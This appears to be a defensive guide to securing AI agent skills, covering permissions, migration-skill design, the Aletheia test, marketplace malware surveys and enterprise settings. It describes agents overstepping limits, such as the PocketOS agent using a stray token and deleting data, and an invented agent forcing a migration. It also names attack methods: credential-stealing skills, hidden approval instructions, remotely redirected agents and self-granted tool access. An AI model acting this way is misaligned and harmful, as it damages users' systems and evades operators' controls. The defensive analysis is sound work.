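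An agent with no production credential can't log in to the live database, whatever it has forgotten or misunderstood, and even if an attacker's text has persuaded it to try. This works only if the agent can't reach a usable credential anywhere. PocketOS's agent, for example, found its token in an unrelated file. The missing credential also blocks legitimate work, so a person or a separate deployment system must make urgent repairs to the live database.

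The written rule is still useful. It may keep the agent from spending twenty turns looking for a way into a system it was never meant to use. It can also express things a credential can't, such as a request to avoid migrations while the finance team closes the month's accounts.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation on permissions: instructions shape what Claude tries to do, but "they don't change what Claude Code allows". A skill's access also depends on where it runs. Its scripts have no network access through Anthropic's API, but in Claude Code they have the same access as any other program on the user's computer unless the sandbox is on.

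In Claude Code, a skill's settings can restrict the agent, which a skill's text can't do. For a rule that must hold every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, which can refuse a tool call and which the harness runs whether or not Claude is following the skill. Anthropic's staff have a skill called `/careful` whose hook blocks several dangerous commands, including `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table. They turn it on only for work near production, because having it on all the time "would drive you insane".

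The hook starts working only when someone invokes the skill, and it checks just the text of shell commands, so it would miss a `DROP TABLE` inside a file that a script sends to the database.

### Does `allowed-tools` restrict anything?

The specification includes an optional field named `allowed-tools`. In Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot, this field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking for approval, but doesn't restrict it to those tools. The name can be mistaken for a limit, and a March 2026 Red Hat article on skill security describes the field as a way to limit the tools available to an agent.

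In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` field approves the listed tools in advance, so Claude can use them without asking for permission. Every other tool remains available under the usual permission rules. Claude can still ask to edit files and run commands when a skill has `allowed-tools: Read`, so this setting doesn't make the skill read-only. GitHub documents similar behaviour for Copilot, which asks for permission before using a tool that isn't on the list. GitHub warns against listing the shell unless the user has reviewed the skill and its scripts and fully trusts their source.

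The specification calls the listed tools "pre-approved", but it marks the field as experimental and warns that support varies between agents. Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and quoted this field as an example. A company that uses several agents should test what the field does in each.

The mistake makes a skill more dangerous without its author realizing it. An author who writes `allowed-tools: Bash` to limit a skill to shell commands has actually approved every shell command in advance, except those that another rule restricts.

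A skill in a downloaded repository can grant itself this access through its `allowed-tools` field. Claude Code applies the field even during a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. A skill can also include commands that the harness runs while loading the skill, before the model sees the instructions. These commands never trigger a permission prompt. Outside auto mode, the skill fails to load if no rule allows them, but its own `allowed-tools` field can provide that permission. Reviewers therefore have to read this field as carefully as the scripts.

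Claude Code has other settings that do restrict the agent. They last for different lengths of time:

| Setting | Effect | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| `allowed-tools` in a skill | Approves tools in advance | At the user's next message |
| `disallowed-tools` in a skill | Removes tools | At the user's next message |
| Hook in a skill | Can refuse tool calls | At the end of the session |
| Deny rule in the permission settings | Refuses matching tool calls | When someone changes the settings |

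Even a careful author could overlook the behavior in the second row. Suppose a skill removes the file-editing tool, makes a plan and asks the user to approve it. When the user types "yes", the restriction ends, although the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. A limit that must still apply after an approval belongs in a hook or a deny rule.

Administrators can set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore `allowed-tools` in personal and project skills. Deny rules and rules that require a prompt override `allowed-tools` whether or not this setting is on.

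### A loose migration skill

A database migration changes how a database stores its data, for example by splitting one column of names into two. Migrations are risky because a wrong one can destroy data, and because the command for a test database often looks almost the same as the command for the live one. Here is an invented skill of a kind that someone might write in a hurry:

```
---
name: database-helper
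description: Helps with databases.
allowed-tools: Bash
---
Bring the database up to date with the code.
The admin password is in config.txt in this folder.
Install any tools you need. If something fails,
try another way. Be careful with production.
```

A developer asks why a customer search is slow. The request involves databases, so the agent loads the skill and decides that the database is out of date. The agent can run shell commands without asking and has an administrator's password, and the only protection for the live database is the phrase "be careful". It installs the newest version of a migration program and starts the migration. When the database rejects the change because another program is using the table, the agent follows the instruction to try another way and disconnects that program.

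### A safer version

```
---
name: migrate-staging-database
description: Applies one reviewed migration to the
  staging database. Not for production or queries.
disable-model-invocation: true
---
1. Run `scripts/migrate.py plan NUMBER` with the
   migration number that the user gave.
2. Show the user the whole plan. Stop and wait.
3. After approval, run `scripts/migrate.py apply NUMBER`.
4. Exit code 2 means the number is wrong. Ask for
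   the right one.
5. If anything refuses access, stop and report the
   exact error. Do not try another command, account
   or credential. Do not edit the script.
```

The skill has no `allowed-tools` field, so the usual permission rules apply. The script accepts only the number of a reviewed migration file and can connect only to staging. Each choice prevents a particular failure and gives something up:

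| Choice | Failure it prevents | Flexibility it removes | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | A question about a slow search starts a migration | The skill can't help with queries or repairs | The harness, which lets only a user start the skill |
| Fixed script inputs | The agent writes a destructive command or picks the wrong database | An unusual migration needs a change to the script | The script, if the agent has no other route to the database |
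| Trial run | Nobody notices that a change affects far more rows than expected | Even a trivial migration takes two steps | The script, if it refuses to apply a migration without a current plan |
| No embedded secrets | Anyone who can read the folder gets the password | The skill needs another system to supply access | Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach |
| Pinned dependencies | A new release changes what the script does or brings in malicious code | Security fixes wait until someone updates the version | The installer, if the script has a lockfile |
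| Stop for approval | The agent applies a plan that the user would have rejected | The migration can't run unattended overnight | The model, unless a permission rule also requires a prompt |
| Stop after a refusal | The agent finds a way round a limit | A mistaken refusal interrupts someone | The model |

Anthropic's authoring guide supports this strictness for migrations. It compares a fragile task to a narrow bridge with cliffs on both sides, and advises giving Claude one exact command and telling it not to add options. For open-ended work such as code review, the guide recommends general directions. Anthropic's staff also warn that overly specific instructions leave Claude unable to adapt, so most skills would lose more than they gain from the approach in the table's third column.

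**Fixed inputs.** Agent Skills' *Using scripts in skills* recommends that scripts accept only a fixed set of values where possible and reject ambiguous input instead of guessing. The safer skill's script has no option for choosing a database, so the agent can't choose the wrong one by mistake.

This holds only if the script is the agent's only way to reach the database. If the agent can read the password, it can ignore the script and log in directly. If it can write to the skill's folder, it can edit the script. Roy's compiler problem arises here too, since the agent can read any password file that a script running under its account can read. The credential has to come from somewhere else, such as a proxy, and should work only on staging.

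Agent Skills recommends a preview option for destructive operations. Anthropic describes a more thorough pattern: Claude writes a plan to a file and carries it out only after a script has checked it. For the migration, `plan` could list the affected tables and the number of rows in each. The script should also save a fingerprint of the migration file and refuse to run `apply` if the file has changed. Otherwise, the migration that runs might not be the one the user approved.

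A preview can still be wrong if the data changes before the migration runs, and some databases can't roll back structural changes. The script should therefore make a backup first, as in Anthropic's example command, `python scripts/migrate.py --verify --backup`.

Red Hat advises never putting credentials in a skill and suggests using automated scanners to find any that people have left there. A password in `SKILL.md` would also enter the conversation and its transcript each time the skill loads.

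Agent Skills recommends pinning versions so that a command behaves the same way over time. But one of its example pins, `beautifulsoup4>=4.12,<5`, is a range that accepts any new release below version 5. An exact version is safer for a migration script, and a lockfile is better still because it also pins the versions of the package's dependencies.

A script can't ask for approval itself, because agents run commands in shells where nobody can type an answer, and a script that waits for one will hang. Agent Skills suggests that authors consider requiring an option such as `--confirm` for destructive operations. That prevents some accidents, but the agent can add the option itself, so it isn't evidence that a person agreed.

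A permission rule that requires a prompt for the `apply` command is stronger, because the harness enforces it. The plan also gives the person something to check. One type of skill at Anthropic adds a delay. It finds storage volumes that seem to have no owner, posts the list to the company chat and waits for a set period before asking the user to confirm the deletion. The delay gives the real owner of a wrongly listed volume time to object, which a prompt to the user alone could not do.

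**After a refusal.** General advice about robust scripts can be dangerous when a script is denied access to something it needs. Anthropic's authoring guide recommends handling errors within the script instead of leaving them to Claude. In its recommended example, a script that isn't allowed to read a file prints "using default" and carries on with empty text. That may be fine for summarising documents, but a migration script that couldn't read its settings and fell back on a default could connect to the wrong database.

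Separating ordinary errors from denials of access helps make a skill safer. Agent Skills recommends different exit codes for different failures, such as invalid input and failed logins. The safer skill uses these codes so that the agent asks about a mistyped number but stops when it is denied access. PocketOS's agent tried to fix a credential mismatch instead of stopping, which led to the deletion.

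Because this skill stops every time, it would turn every false block by an automated reviewer into an interruption, even though a single retry is usually enough. That seems acceptable for a migration, which people run rarely and can't always undo, but it would be a nuisance in a skill that formats code.

The last two rows of the table still depend on the model. Setting `disable-model-invocation` has a similar limit. If Claude tries to start the skill on its own, Claude Code blocks the attempt but only instructs Claude not to reproduce the steps some other way. If the agent ignores instructions, a credential that works only in staging limits the damage to a copy of the system that the company can rebuild.

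### Removing permissions one at a time

Anthropic recommends testing a skill by running the same realistic requests with and without it. The comparison shows whether the skill helps, but not whether it requests more access than it needs.

In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a test for unnecessary permissions. They built it for repository rule files, which an attacker can alter to make an agent take actions the developer didn't ask for. In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but a rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside computer before finishing.

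Aletheia first has a language model translate the rule file into a list of permissions. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the outside computer. Aletheia then runs the agent in a sandbox that grants all three, plus the basic access the task needs. It reruns the agent once for each permission, with only that permission removed. Every run starts from the same copy of the project and includes the full rule file, so the agent still reads the instruction to upload. A rule file with *n* permissions needs *n* + 1 runs, or four in this case.

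After each run, ordinary software tests check whether the renamed function works. Let *C* be the full set-up, *C₋ₚ* the set-up without permission *p*, and *A* the set of operations that a set-up allows. Aletheia calls *p* unnecessary for the task when:

> the run under *C* passes, the run under *C₋ₚ* passes, and *A*(*C₋ₚ*) ⊊ *A*(*C*)

The last condition is that removing the permission must reduce what the agent can do. If the rule file also lists permission to read the whole folder containing the archive, the agent can still read the archive without the separate archive permission. A successful run then wouldn't show whether the agent needed the archive. If Aletheia finds at least one unnecessary permission, it flags the rule file as suspicious.

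Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 rule files containing attacks and 85 harmless ones, 80 of which came from real projects. It flagged all the attacks and 3 of the harmless files (3.5%). With so few harmless files, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 1% to 10%. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

The perfect detection rate is less impressive because every test used the same small renaming task. Renaming a function requires editing a file and perhaps running some tests, and Aletheia's basic access already covers both, so almost anything else a rule file requests is unnecessary. In each attack, the translation step found something to remove, and the agent could still finish the job without it. But the tests don't show how well Aletheia would separate good requests from bad ones in a task that needs network access. The attacks also came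 from an existing collection, so they were probably not designed to evade this test.

Shi and colleagues used one model, GPT-5.5, both to translate the rules and to do the work, and they did not compare Aletheia with other defences. They caution that an unnecessary permission isn't proof of malice, since a legitimate rule may require a permission that only other tasks need. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have failed for another reason. Two permissions that are each unnecessary may not both be removable. For example, an agent with two editing tools may be able to work without either one but still need the other.

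### How far this applies to skills

Shi and colleagues tested no skills, so the numbers should not carry over, but the basic method should, because an agent following a skill also has to do things that need access. SkillScope, which they name as the closest related work, does test skills. It removes or neutralises suspect actions and checks whether the task can still proceed.

Scripts are one obstacle to adapting Aletheia for skills, because Aletheia gets its list of permissions from the text of a rule file. A skill's `SKILL.md` might contain only "run `migrate.py`", while the script reads files and contacts servers that the text leaves out. The adapted version would also have to analyse the code or record what the script does when it runs. Malicious skills would be the hardest case, since the people who write them have every reason to hide what a script does.

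The choice of test task also matters more for a skill than for a rule file. A rule file normally applies to all work on a project, so a generic task is a reasonable first test. But testing a migration skill on a renaming task would make its database access look unnecessary.

Even a test on a well-chosen migration could mislead. Suppose the safer skill can restore the database from a backup when a migration fails. If the test migration succeeds, removing that ability makes no difference, so the test would mark it as unnecessary. If the company then removed it, the skill couldn't restore the database when a later migration failed. The tests need to include a failing migration, a mistyped number and a refused login, and someone who knows the job should look at each flagged permission before removing it.

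## Reviewing skills before staff may use them

A company can write its own skills carefully, but its staff will also find skills online that already seem to do the job. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skills.sh, a popular marketplace, tracked more than 1.55 million skills in September 2026. Many companies will want a curated catalogue of skills that they have reviewed and approved for their staff.

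### Installing a skill and installing software

A skill is much like a software package. A stranger may have written it, it may depend on other packages, and the person installing it often doesn't read it. So the checks that companies already use for software, such as malware scans and fixed versions, are a sensible start.

A skill can do harm without containing any code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that asks an agent to summarise the user's SSH keys and include them in its reply. A malware scanner would find nothing in that skill, but the keys would end up in the conversation. Of the skills analysed in the paper, 88.5% contained only instructions.

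A skill needs no permissions of its own, because it directs an agent that already has some. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes installing a skill as granting it authority over the agent's existing access. The same skill may be harmless in an empty container and dangerous on a laptop with a production token, so approval for one environment shouldn't automatically apply to another.

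Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 marketplace listings for skills in July and August 2026. Half showed evidence that the skill could run shell commands, and 13% that it could access credentials. Only 770 listings declared any tools in the `allowed-tools` field, and 59% of those declared less than the skill could do, so a reviewer has to inspect the skill's folder itself.

### Malicious, careless and changed skills

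A malicious skill is written to harm its users. Liu and colleagues found a "cloud backup" skill, downloaded 2,847 times, whose script collected API keys, SSH configuration and Git credentials and sent them to an outside address.

A careless skill creates an opening for attackers even though its author means no harm, for example if its folder contains a password or it tells the agent to print an API key. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found secrets in 34 skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Some of these secrets looked like accidental leaks.

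Some skills are safe when someone reviews them but become unsafe later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, reports that attackers cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

A skill's behavior can also change without a new version. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, told agents to check the site regularly for new instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that this let the site's operator redirect the agents of 1.5 million users. Dependencies create a similar risk. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,830 of the 2,871 listings that declared a dependency left at least one without a fixed version.

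### What the two main surveys counted

Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. Their best-known result is that 26.1% of these had a vulnerability.

They searched the skills for suspicious patterns in code and text, then had a language model judge the ones that matched. Their definition of a vulnerability was broad. It covered deliberate malware, insecure code and any pattern that could enable harm, such as a dependency without a fixed version. By the most serious pattern in each skill, the 26.1% breaks down as follows:

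- 5.2% had a high-severity pattern, such as hidden instructions or credential harvesting.
- 8.1% had a medium-severity pattern, such as sending data to an outside address, which could be innocent.
- 12.8% had only low-severity patterns, which usually reflect poor habits.

The researchers examined the 87 highest-risk skills by hand and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23, so even the size of the first group is not a count of malware.

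For their ToxicSkills study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, covering everything ClawHub had hosted up to February 3, 2026. They separately checked the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. Their scanner combined fixed rules with language models and flagged 534 of the 3,984 skills (13.4%) for a critical issue, meaning prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. Less serious issues included reading web pages and having access to money.

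The team then confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. This is a minimum, because they didn't have time to check everything the scanner flagged.

Snyk (2026) announced the study with a headline about 1,467 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 36% of skills. In the technical report, however, 1,467 is the number of skills with a security issue of any severity, and prompt injection appears in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. The error has spread to Jiang and colleagues, who first describe the 36.8% correctly, as the share of skills with at least one flaw, but later call it a "malicious-skill rate".

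### Why a flagged skill may be harmless

Scanners flag skills that test a company's defences because these skills have to look for credentials and sensitive files. Liu and colleagues' method flagged 67.4% of security skills, but about two thirds of the 60 flagged skills they reviewed by hand behaved like legitimate tools.

A skill can also be risky without being malicious. Pandey and colleagues rated intent and exposure separately, and 1,306 of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure showed no sign of malicious intent. They read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no missed threats. A deployment skill might well be benign but high-exposure, since it can do a lot of damage while working as its author promised.

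Later surveys also used different standards. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counts skills that researchers confirmed as malicious by running them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) counts skills that hide an attack behind a useful function, and leaves out openly labelled hacking tools. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports ClawHub's own automated verdicts.

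| Source | Skills | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | Any risky pattern | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed by behaviour | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Automated verdict of "malicious" | 206 (0.3%) |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | Hidden attacks, confirmed in a sample of flagged skills | 82 (0.06%) |
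| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Automated verdict of "malicious" or "suspicious" | 338 (5.4%) |

These percentages don't show whether marketplaces became safer or more dangerous, because the researchers sampled different places, counted different things and confirmed their findings in different ways.

A few attackers can also change the totals quickly. The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, and 824 among more than 10,700 by February 16, 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a larger count for the same campaign, with at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, 677 of them from one account. Publishing required only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old. *MalSkillBench* (2026) finds that 86.6% of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it examines were used to deliver ordinary malware.

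### What the marketplaces did

ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious, and in June announced a partnership with NVIDIA for further screening. Marketplaces also removed all 157 skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* reported.

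Removal was sometimes slow. Eight of the 76 skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious were still available when its study came out. Unit 42 found that a server from the early attacks was still in use more than three months after it was exposed.

According to Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation behind OpenClaw, ClawHub now checks a skill before listing it. Three scanners examine the skill, a language model weighs their results and gives a verdict, and ClawHub produces a "skill card" documenting it. Signing was still a proposal in May 2026. But Pandey and colleagues found no mention in ClawHub's documentation of a mandatory review before publication, so a company shouldn't assume that a listed skill has passed one.

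ClawHub's verdicts are also hard to use as a simple filter. ClawHub labelled 25,504 skills (38% of the total) "suspicious". Many of these may be useful skills with broad access, and only the company can judge whether its staff need that access.

### A review process for a company's catalogue

Suppose a developer asks to add a public database-migration skill to the company's catalogue. A thorough review could have eight steps:

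| Step | What it can find or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name an owner | A skill that nobody maintains or answers for | Any flaw the owner doesn't look for |
| Read the text and code | Hidden instructions, passwords, needless access | Content that the skill downloads later |
| Run automated scans | Known malware, secrets, suspicious patterns | New attacks and harm that depends on context |
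| Try it in a sandbox | Files, commands and connections it uses | Anything the trial doesn't trigger |
| Fix the version | Unreviewed changes to the skill and its dependencies | Flaws already in that version |
| Sign the approved copy | Changes made after approval | Whether the approved copy was safe |
| Release it to a small group | Failures in everyday work | Rare or delayed harm |
| Prepare for removal | Continued use of a bad skill | Damage already done |

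The owner should be an employee who understands migrations, since a public author may be anonymous.

The reviewer should open a skill's raw file, because a formatted view can hide text. Liu and colleagues found a code-review skill with hidden comments that told the agent to approve any code carrying a certain label. Their reviewers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill, so one person would need 25 to 50 hours to read 100 skills. Two experienced reviewers initially disagreed on 34 of 200 skills, mostly because the same code could be a normal feature or an attack. A reviewer who knows what a skill is for can more easily tell which it is.

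Liu and colleagues' scanning system caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills in its test set and wrongly flagged 8 others. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners and found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one. The scanners look for different things, so running several makes sense. Reviewers should look more closely at any flagged skill and shouldn't treat a clean result as approval.

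The reviewer runs the skill in a trial with fake credentials and a copy of the staging database, and records what it does. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly every skill in their sample this way. Half seemed able to use a shell, but only about one in twelve did so during the trial. In one group of skills, a setup script that changes the agent's permanent configuration never ran because no instruction mentioned it, but someone reading the folder could have found it.

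The company keeps its own copy of the migration skill and its dependencies, so the public author can't change what staff use. If the skill fetches instructions from a website, those instructions can still change, so the reviewer has to remove that step or the company has to leave the site off the sandbox's allowlist. A signature is useful only if the installation tool checks it and rejects altered copies.

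Deleting a skill's catalogue entry leaves copies on laptops and in code repositories, so the company needs a record of where those copies are. If the skill was malicious, the company also has to replace any credentials the skill could have read.

### Trust tiers and limits on sources

Approval doesn't have to be all or nothing. Jiang and colleagues propose four trust tiers:

1. The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
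2. It can also read the instructions.
3. It can act on them, but only with approval for each action or inside a restricted sandbox.
4. It can act without individual approvals, within set permissions and under monitoring.

An unknown skill starts in the first tier. It can move up after the company verifies its source, and the last tier also requires repeated safe use. A single safety violation should move it down.

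The second tier is weaker than it looks because once the agent has read the instructions, it may follow them with whatever tools it has. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, saying the tier works only if the harness blocks tool use while the agent reads. The third tier's strength depends heavily on which option a company chooses. People approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, so a restricted sandbox is probably a better choice than human approval.

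Promotion for good behaviour also lets attackers wait until a skill is promoted before making it harmful. A skill's record should apply only to the exact version that earned it, and any update should send the skill back for review. The tiers are a proposal, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether they reduce harm.

A company can also restrict where skills come from. In Claude Code, administrators can use the `strictKnownMarketplaces` setting to limit which plugin marketplaces staff can add. Developers can still copy a skill's folder by hand or receive one with a downloaded repository. The setting that makes Claude Code ignore `allowed-tools` in such skills stops them from approving their own tools, but the agent can still follow their instructions. The sandbox and the agent's credentials then determine how much damage those instructions can do.

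### Do curated skills improve results?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills that people had written and checked. Each task ran in a fresh container, and ordinary software tests decided whether the agent had succeeded. The skills had to contain general expertise, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a task's solution.

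The latest version covers 18 combinations of model and harness. Curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, but the success rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. Software engineering gained 11.6 points, less than most other fields.

For three combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before attempting the task:

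| Agent | No skills | Curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | −11.5 points |

These losses are much larger than the 1.3 points that Jiang and colleagues cite from an earlier version. Some self-written skills contained errors stated with confidence, and in other cases the agent never found the skill it had written.

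The benchmark probably overstates the gain from an ordinary skill catalogue. Its maintainers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average, and the skills were already matched to the tasks.

Han and colleagues got a very different result when they tested 98 public skills for software work. They wrote ten tasks for each skill and ran the tasks with and without the skill on four combinations of model and harness. The average share of passed checks rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm and 92 had no detectable effect.

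Even those six need some caution, because a test at the usual 5% threshold would pick out about five of the 98 skills even if none had any effect. The largest gain looks real, though. A skill for a configuration library raised the score by 17.7 points, apparently because agents without it often wrote their own code instead of using the library. The worst skill lowered the score by 17.0 points, and in the records, agents followed its templates over the task's explicit instructions.

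The two benchmarks tested different kinds of skills and tasks, which helps explain their different averages. Li and colleagues mostly tested specialised work with skills chosen for it, while Han and colleagues tested popular skills on programming tasks that agents already did fairly well. A skill covering a company's otherwise undocumented billing rules is more like the first case, and a public guide to writing tests is more like the second.

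A large catalogue can also make good skills harder to use. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 SkillsBench tasks. The model solved 55.4% when it had to load the curated skills and 51.2% when it could choose whether to load them, which fell to 43.5% when irrelevant skills were added. When it had to search a collection of about 34,000 skills that included the curated ones, it solved 40.1%, compared with about 35% with no skills. These results are a reason to keep the catalogue small, even if doing so does not improve safety.

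People may not need to write skills themselves. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a 60.7% success rate on SkillsBench with skills that a program had optimised, compared with 56.4% with human-curated skills and 45.5% with no skills. Skills that the agent wrote itself, without that optimisation, reached 42.9%. Testing and revision may therefore matter more than who wrote the first draft.

### Delays and stale skills

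Slow reviews may encourage staff to copy skills from elsewhere. Companies can reduce the delay by matching the review to the access a skill needs. About half of the listings Pandey and colleagues studied scored zero for exposure, and most of these were style guides and reference material. Such skills could get a short review, but someone should still open the folder, because at least 1,250 of the zero-scoring listings had a capability the researchers considered elevated.

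A company can also test whether a skill is useful before anyone spends hours on a full review. It could run ten realistic tasks with and without the skill, in a sandbox with fake credentials. Han and colleagues' results suggest that many public coding skills would show no clear benefit, and developers would lose little if the company refused those. Ten tasks can miss a small gain, so the skill's owner should be able to argue for an exception.

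Approved skills also become outdated. Pinned versions delay security fixes, and a change of model can matter as much. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same skills with nine combinations of model and harness in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. On 36.78% of tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. The owner of the migration skill should therefore repeat the comparison whenever the company changes its model or harness, and remove the skill if the agent now does better without it.

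## Setting one policy for a company and checking that it works

The sandboxes, domain lists and permission rules described so far are mostly settings, which developers can normally change on their own laptops. A company that wants the same limits for everyone needs settings that staff can't change and a way to check that the limits are in force.

### Managed settings and personal preferences

Managed settings are configuration that administrators set and users cannot override. A preference is a developer's own choice, usually stored in a file on their machine. A managed setting overrides a conflicting preference, but only where the product lets administrators manage that setting.

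GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) listed five Copilot settings that a company could manage when the feature launched in July. They covered plugins, plugin marketplaces, the model and whether developers could skip approval prompts. If a developer's own settings file turns on the mode that skips prompts but the company's file forbids it, Copilot follows the company's file and keeps showing the prompts. The developer's file still applies to settings that the company can't manage.

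A managed default is weaker than a managed restriction. In Claude Code, administrators can use `defaultMode` to set the starting mode for sessions, but developers can ordinarily switch modes with a key press. Administrators can also remove auto mode altogether with `disableAutoMode`. Anthropic reports that one customer, Garner Health, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, but that default alone doesn't prevent them from switching to another mode.

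### OpenAI's rules for its own developers

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes how the company configures Codex for its own staff and includes parts of the configuration files. The strictest rules are in `requirements.toml`, which users can't override. OpenAI distributes its rules from the cloud, through Apple's system for managing company Macs, and in files on each machine. This lets it keep a common baseline while trying different configurations on particular teams.

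Suppose a developer is tired of refusals and selects Full Access. Codex can't run in that mode because the requirements file permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes. The developer has to work in one of those and request exceptions one at a time.

OpenAI also tries to reduce the need for exceptions. Its configuration automatically lets Codex write anywhere in `~/development`, the folder where its developers keep their projects. However, this lets an agent working on one project change all the others.

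Next, the developer's agent tries to download documentation from an unfamiliar site. The proxy allows domains on its allowlist, such as OpenAI's own, and refuses blocked ones, such as pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. A site on neither list needs approval from Auto-review, which can give it without interrupting the developer. Blocking a domain is therefore stricter than leaving it off the allowlist.

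Two entries in this network policy could create risks for a company that copies it. One lets Codex connect to programs on the same laptop, which it needs to do to test web applications, but this may also expose other local services. The other allows every address under openai.com, including OpenAI's API. The attack on Cowork sent files out through Anthropic's API using the attacker's own key, so allowing a domain like this is safe only if something also checks whose key each request carries.

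Finally, the agent runs `kubectl get pods`, which lists the programs running on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers managed together). One of OpenAI's command rules allows any command that begins with `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` or `kubectl logs`, so this one runs outside the sandbox without approval. The rule doesn't cover `kubectl delete`.

The rule matches only the beginning of a command, so it also allows `kubectl get secrets`. That command is read-only and can't damage the cluster, but with the right option it prints stored passwords. Combining the rule with a cluster login that has no permission to read secrets is safer.

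OpenAI also requires developers to log in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace. Sessions on a personal account might bypass the workspace's controls and would not appear in its activity logs. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store instead of in an ordinary file.

In the published examples, the login rule and the logging settings appear in `config.toml`, which normally holds preferences. A company copying these settings should deliver them in a form that staff can't edit, then test this by trying to change them. OpenAI's article gives no figures on how often its rules stopped anything harmful, so it is more useful as a guide to building a policy than as evidence of how well one works.

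### The same controls in Claude Code and Copilot

| What the company controls | Codex at OpenAI | Claude Code | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes | Permits two sandbox modes | Sets the starting mode; can remove auto mode | Can stop staff from skipping approval prompts |
| Network | Allowed and blocked domains, with approval for the rest | Allowed domains for shell commands, if the sandbox is on | Can require a prompt before Copilot fetches a web address |
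| Commands | Rules based on how a command begins | Permission rules, plus extra rules for the automated reviewer | Can require a prompt before a command runs |

These controls protect in different ways. OpenAI's list of sandbox modes keeps a boundary in place whatever anyone decides. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) introduced Copilot's control over skipped prompts in June 2026. Software enforces this setting, but the setting guarantees only that a person sees a prompt. Testers in Anthropic's study rarely stopped a dangerous command, so a guaranteed prompt may not add much protection.

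Claude Code's "hard deny" rules have a similar weakness. Administrators can list actions that the automated reviewer should never approve, even if a user asks for them. But the reviewer is a model and may not recognise a listed action. A developer can also leave auto mode and run the command another way.

A policy also has to cover every program that staff use the agent through. Copilot's managed settings first applied to its terminal version and the VS Code editor. In late July, GitHub (2026) extended them to the Copilot app and the cloud agent, and warned that "your governance is only as strong as its least-covered surface". The restrictions on plugins and marketplaces now apply to the cloud agent, but the extension left the control over skipped prompts covering only the interactive programs.

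Later still, in September, the Copilot app and terminal version began to respect administrators' lists of excluded files, which Copilot won't use as context, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). Roy's compiler problem may still apply if Copilot is allowed to run a command that can print an excluded file. GitHub's *Copilot on web expands conversation controls* mentions central lists of permitted and forbidden MCP servers. In November, KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reported a setting that requires staff to install skills, hooks and MCP servers only through plugins.

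Copilot picks up a changed policy within about an hour, or immediately if the developer restarts it or signs in again. An hour is fine for routine changes but slow when a company has just learned that an approved plugin is malicious. In that case, administrators should tell staff to restart Copilot.

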